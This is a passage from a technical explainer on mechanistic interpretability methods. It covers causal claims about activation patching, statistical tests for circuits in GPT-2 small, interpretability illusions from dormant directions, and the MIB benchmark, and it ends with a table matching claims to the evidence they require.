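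Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about models largely unverifiable. Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: infer the unobserved factors from what happened, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, because the other two require a causal model of how the unobserved factors interact.

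This standard seems too strict for claims about specific activations. The weights and the prompt fix the activations, so there are no hidden factors to infer. Researchers can find the effect of changing one head's output on a prompt by making that change and rerunning the prompt.

The argument is stronger for interventions that nobody has run and for claims about concepts. The claim "If the model had not recognised 'John' as the repeated name, it would have answered 'John'" doesn't specify which activations to change, what values to give them or whether backup heads are allowed to respond, and different choices could give different answers. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching gives the true counterfactual. Their paper is also inconsistent about interchange interventions, which its checklist puts at the third level but its classification of methods puts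 at the second.

### How often do claims go beyond the evidence?

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims they could classify, the wording could suggest a higher level of the hierarchy than the method supported. Usually, researchers had intervened on a model and then written about "the circuit" or what a head "performs". Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%.

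The figure is a rough estimate. A language model made the original classifications, with some human checking. When seven models repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the rate ranged from 34% to 66%. The study also counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although its own checklist treats it as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording and did not test whether the findings were correct.

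### Testing one claim for generality

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they measured, which interventions they used and which alternative explanations their evidence leaves open. Researchers who apply a result to a new setting must also justify doing so, given how that setting differs from the one tested. Pearl and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim call an effect "transportable" when such a justification exists.

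For example, Joshi and colleagues discuss patching head 9.6, one of the name movers in GPT-2 small. They say a successful patch shows that intervening on the head changes the model's behaviour under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the head is "the IOI mechanism" or that the result holds for all similar prompts.

Later evidence allows a fuller test of Wang and colleagues' claim that the name movers attend to the right name and copy it to the output. The quantity to measure is the heads' direct effect on the logit difference, averaged over IOI prompts. The result depends heavily on the intervention, because backup heads compensate for most of the effect of removing the name movers. The backup heads also count against any claim that only the name movers do the copying.

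The part of the claim about copying generalises better than the part about how a name mover finds the right name. Wang and colleagues' tests on names outside the task support the copying part, but head 9.9 uses different signals to find the right name in the two name orders. The apparent name movers in Pythia 1B show that neither part automatically applies to other models.

Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, would judge interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about a different goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. For instance, the invented head that copies the first name would pass any test in which the right name always came first.

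### Circuit criteria as statistical tests

Wang and colleagues' criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality produce scores, but no rule for when a score is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. In three of them, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, and a circuit passes if the data do not refute it:

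- Equivalence: the circuit scores higher than the full model on roughly half the prompts, |P(circuit scores higher) − ½| < 0.1.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the scores of the remaining model are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, at least 90% of the time. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

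Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two were in small transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from known programs, and these passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits in GPT-2 small, for IOI and for choosing a later year, failed all three. They could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and half from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

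The equivalence test checks only how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 higher on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 3 points higher on half the prompts and 3 points lower on the rest would pass. A flawed circuit can also pass any of the three tests if there are too few prompts to expose the flaw, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

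Two further tests reverse the burden of proof by requiring the circuit to beat random circuits. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing it also did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the model. These results show that the circuit is not an arbitrary part of the model, but the comparison favours the circuit because researchers had selected it for its performance. The untrained network that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends would be a stricter control.

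Shi and colleagues found that ablating the whole model did less damage on IOI than ablating only the circuit when they replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They suspected an artifact of the data. In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the heads outside the circuit push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is removed, which suggests a more specific explanation.

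More recent tests of specificity and transfer answer questions that a comparison with random circuits can't.

### States the model never reaches

An intervention can also mislead by putting a model into a state that no prompt produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with a network that has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

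y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals the input. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output.

If the input is 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). Replacing the third unit with its value for an input of 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the network never uses these units to carry the input to the output. The difference in the first unit causes the patch to activate the second, which is zero on every normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues described in 2026 arise in much the same way.

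Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small. They chose an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to IOI, and used DAS to search it for a direction that would determine which name the name movers attend to.

| What they patched | Average fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% (a rise) |
| One direction in the MLP block | 46.7% |
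| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the block's output | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

A single direction in the block had a much larger effect than the whole block, which is a warning sign. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. Such parts are easy to find because the block converts 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions cannot affect the output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and further experiments supported its role.

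The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. Makelov and colleagues show that a small edit to a layer's weights can change a fact the model recalls by activating a dormant path, even if the layer did not store that fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the test for illusions can reject genuine mechanisms. In the three-unit network, they take the direction of the third unit, which carries the input, and remove the part that doesn't affect the output, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the correct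 unit.

However, that result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length gives a patched state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 at that length, so this small network can't show whether the test separates real mechanisms from illusory ones. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their example, because rotating the hidden units would exchange the roles of the two directions.

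Wu, Geiger and colleagues also note that patching the direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer on at most 4.2% of prompts, compared with about 85% for swaps in some of their own work. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. Either way, the result is poor evidence that the intact model stores the names' positions in that block.

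The disagreement is partly about what the patch is supposed to explain. A dormant path is part of a network's causal organisation, because some interventions would make it affect the output, but it is not part of the explanation of a normal run.

### Measuring and reducing the disturbance

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this problem in three kinds of intervention: patching along an average difference between groups of prompts, sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into features) and DAS. It compared normal activations with those produced by each intervention, using earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the distance was larger than between two sets of normal activations, even though such interventions can change behaviour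 very accurately.

An unusual state is not harmful in itself. In the three-unit network, setting the first unit to 1,000 would have no effect on the output, while a small change to the second unit would activate a path the network never normally uses. Researchers therefore need to know which part of an unusual state produced the effect. They can remove the parts of a direction that cannot affect the output and check whether the rest varies on normal prompts. Makelov and colleagues also recommend testing the proposed mechanism's intermediate steps, not just its final effect.

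Replacing a whole component's output with its value from a real prompt is safer than adding noise or patching an arbitrary direction. But the combination of activations can still be new, since the patched component reflects one prompt and the rest of the model another. Keeping feature directions closer to right angles with each other may also help. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a penalty that did this reduced interference between interventions.

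### Models with a known mechanism

Shi and colleagues could check that their tests accept correct circuits by using networks compiled by Tracr, where the correct circuit is known. GPT-2 small has no such reference for checking a proposed circuit.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a model trained to do IOI with a known circuit, following the approach of an earlier benchmark, InterpBench. It uses AUROC to measure how well a method's scores separate the circuit's edges from the rest. AUROC is the chance that a random edge in the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

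Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark mostly uses ordinary language models, for which no answer key exists. It has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. One track compares methods for finding circuits. It calculates the faithfulness f of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combines the results into two scores, where k is the proportion of edges kept:

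CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far their behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. If one method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at nearly every size and another's had 0.9, the first method would score better on CPR (about 1.2 against 0.9) and the second on CMD (about 0.1 against 0.2). CPR is therefore more suitable for finding the parts that help a model do the task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it.

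The other track uses interchange interventions to test whether methods can find a variable of a proposed algorithm in the model's activations. In the first results, from April 2025, DAS did best on this track, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each part's contribution or learned which parts to keep.

A hidden test set makes overfitting harder. For IOI, it contains names and objects that aren't in the public data, but success on these doesn't show that a circuit works for new sentence structures. Another weakness is that a swap in the variables track can succeed with a variable the model does not use. This may be true of the carried 1, one of the benchmark's arithmetic variables, in Llama 3.1 8B.

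A method that finds every edge of the one intended circuit in a compiled network may still fail on a trained language model, which may have backups, several circuits that pass the same test, and parts that serve many tasks. Miller and colleagues found that even in a compiled network, whether an edge counts as part of the circuit can depend on the ablation used. Failure on a compiled network is more informative than success, because a method that can't find a simple mechanism whose location we know is unlikely to be reliable on a more complicated one.

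### Matching claims to evidence

The table summarises the minimum evidence for four kinds of claim. The numbers in the first and last example sentences are invented.

| Claim about | Minimum evidence | Commonest failure | A correct statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| This run | A patch on that prompt, specifying the replacement value and whether later parts could respond | Concluding that a part did nothing because removing it had no effect | "On this prompt, replacing the head's output with its output from the Alice-and-Tom prompt lowered the logit difference by 2.0." |
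| This set of prompts | Average effects and their spread, with a stated sample, ablation and metric, and a comparison with random parts | Treating the average as true of every prompt, or the circuit as the only one | "Over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts with unrelated names, restoring head 9.9's output raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average." |
| This model's organisation | Correct predictions on new prompts and under new interventions across a stated range, with checks for backups and alternative circuits | Extending a result from one wording or name order to the whole task | "In GPT-2 small, the name movers promote whichever name they attend to, for nearly all the names tested." |
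| This algorithm | Swaps that match the algorithm on new inputs under a restricted map, and evidence that the model uses the variable when nobody intervenes | Crediting the network with a variable that the map or the patch created | "For single-digit inputs, swaps under a linear map matched 'add a and b, then add c' on 94% of new pairs, and removing the variable stopped the network from adding correctly." |
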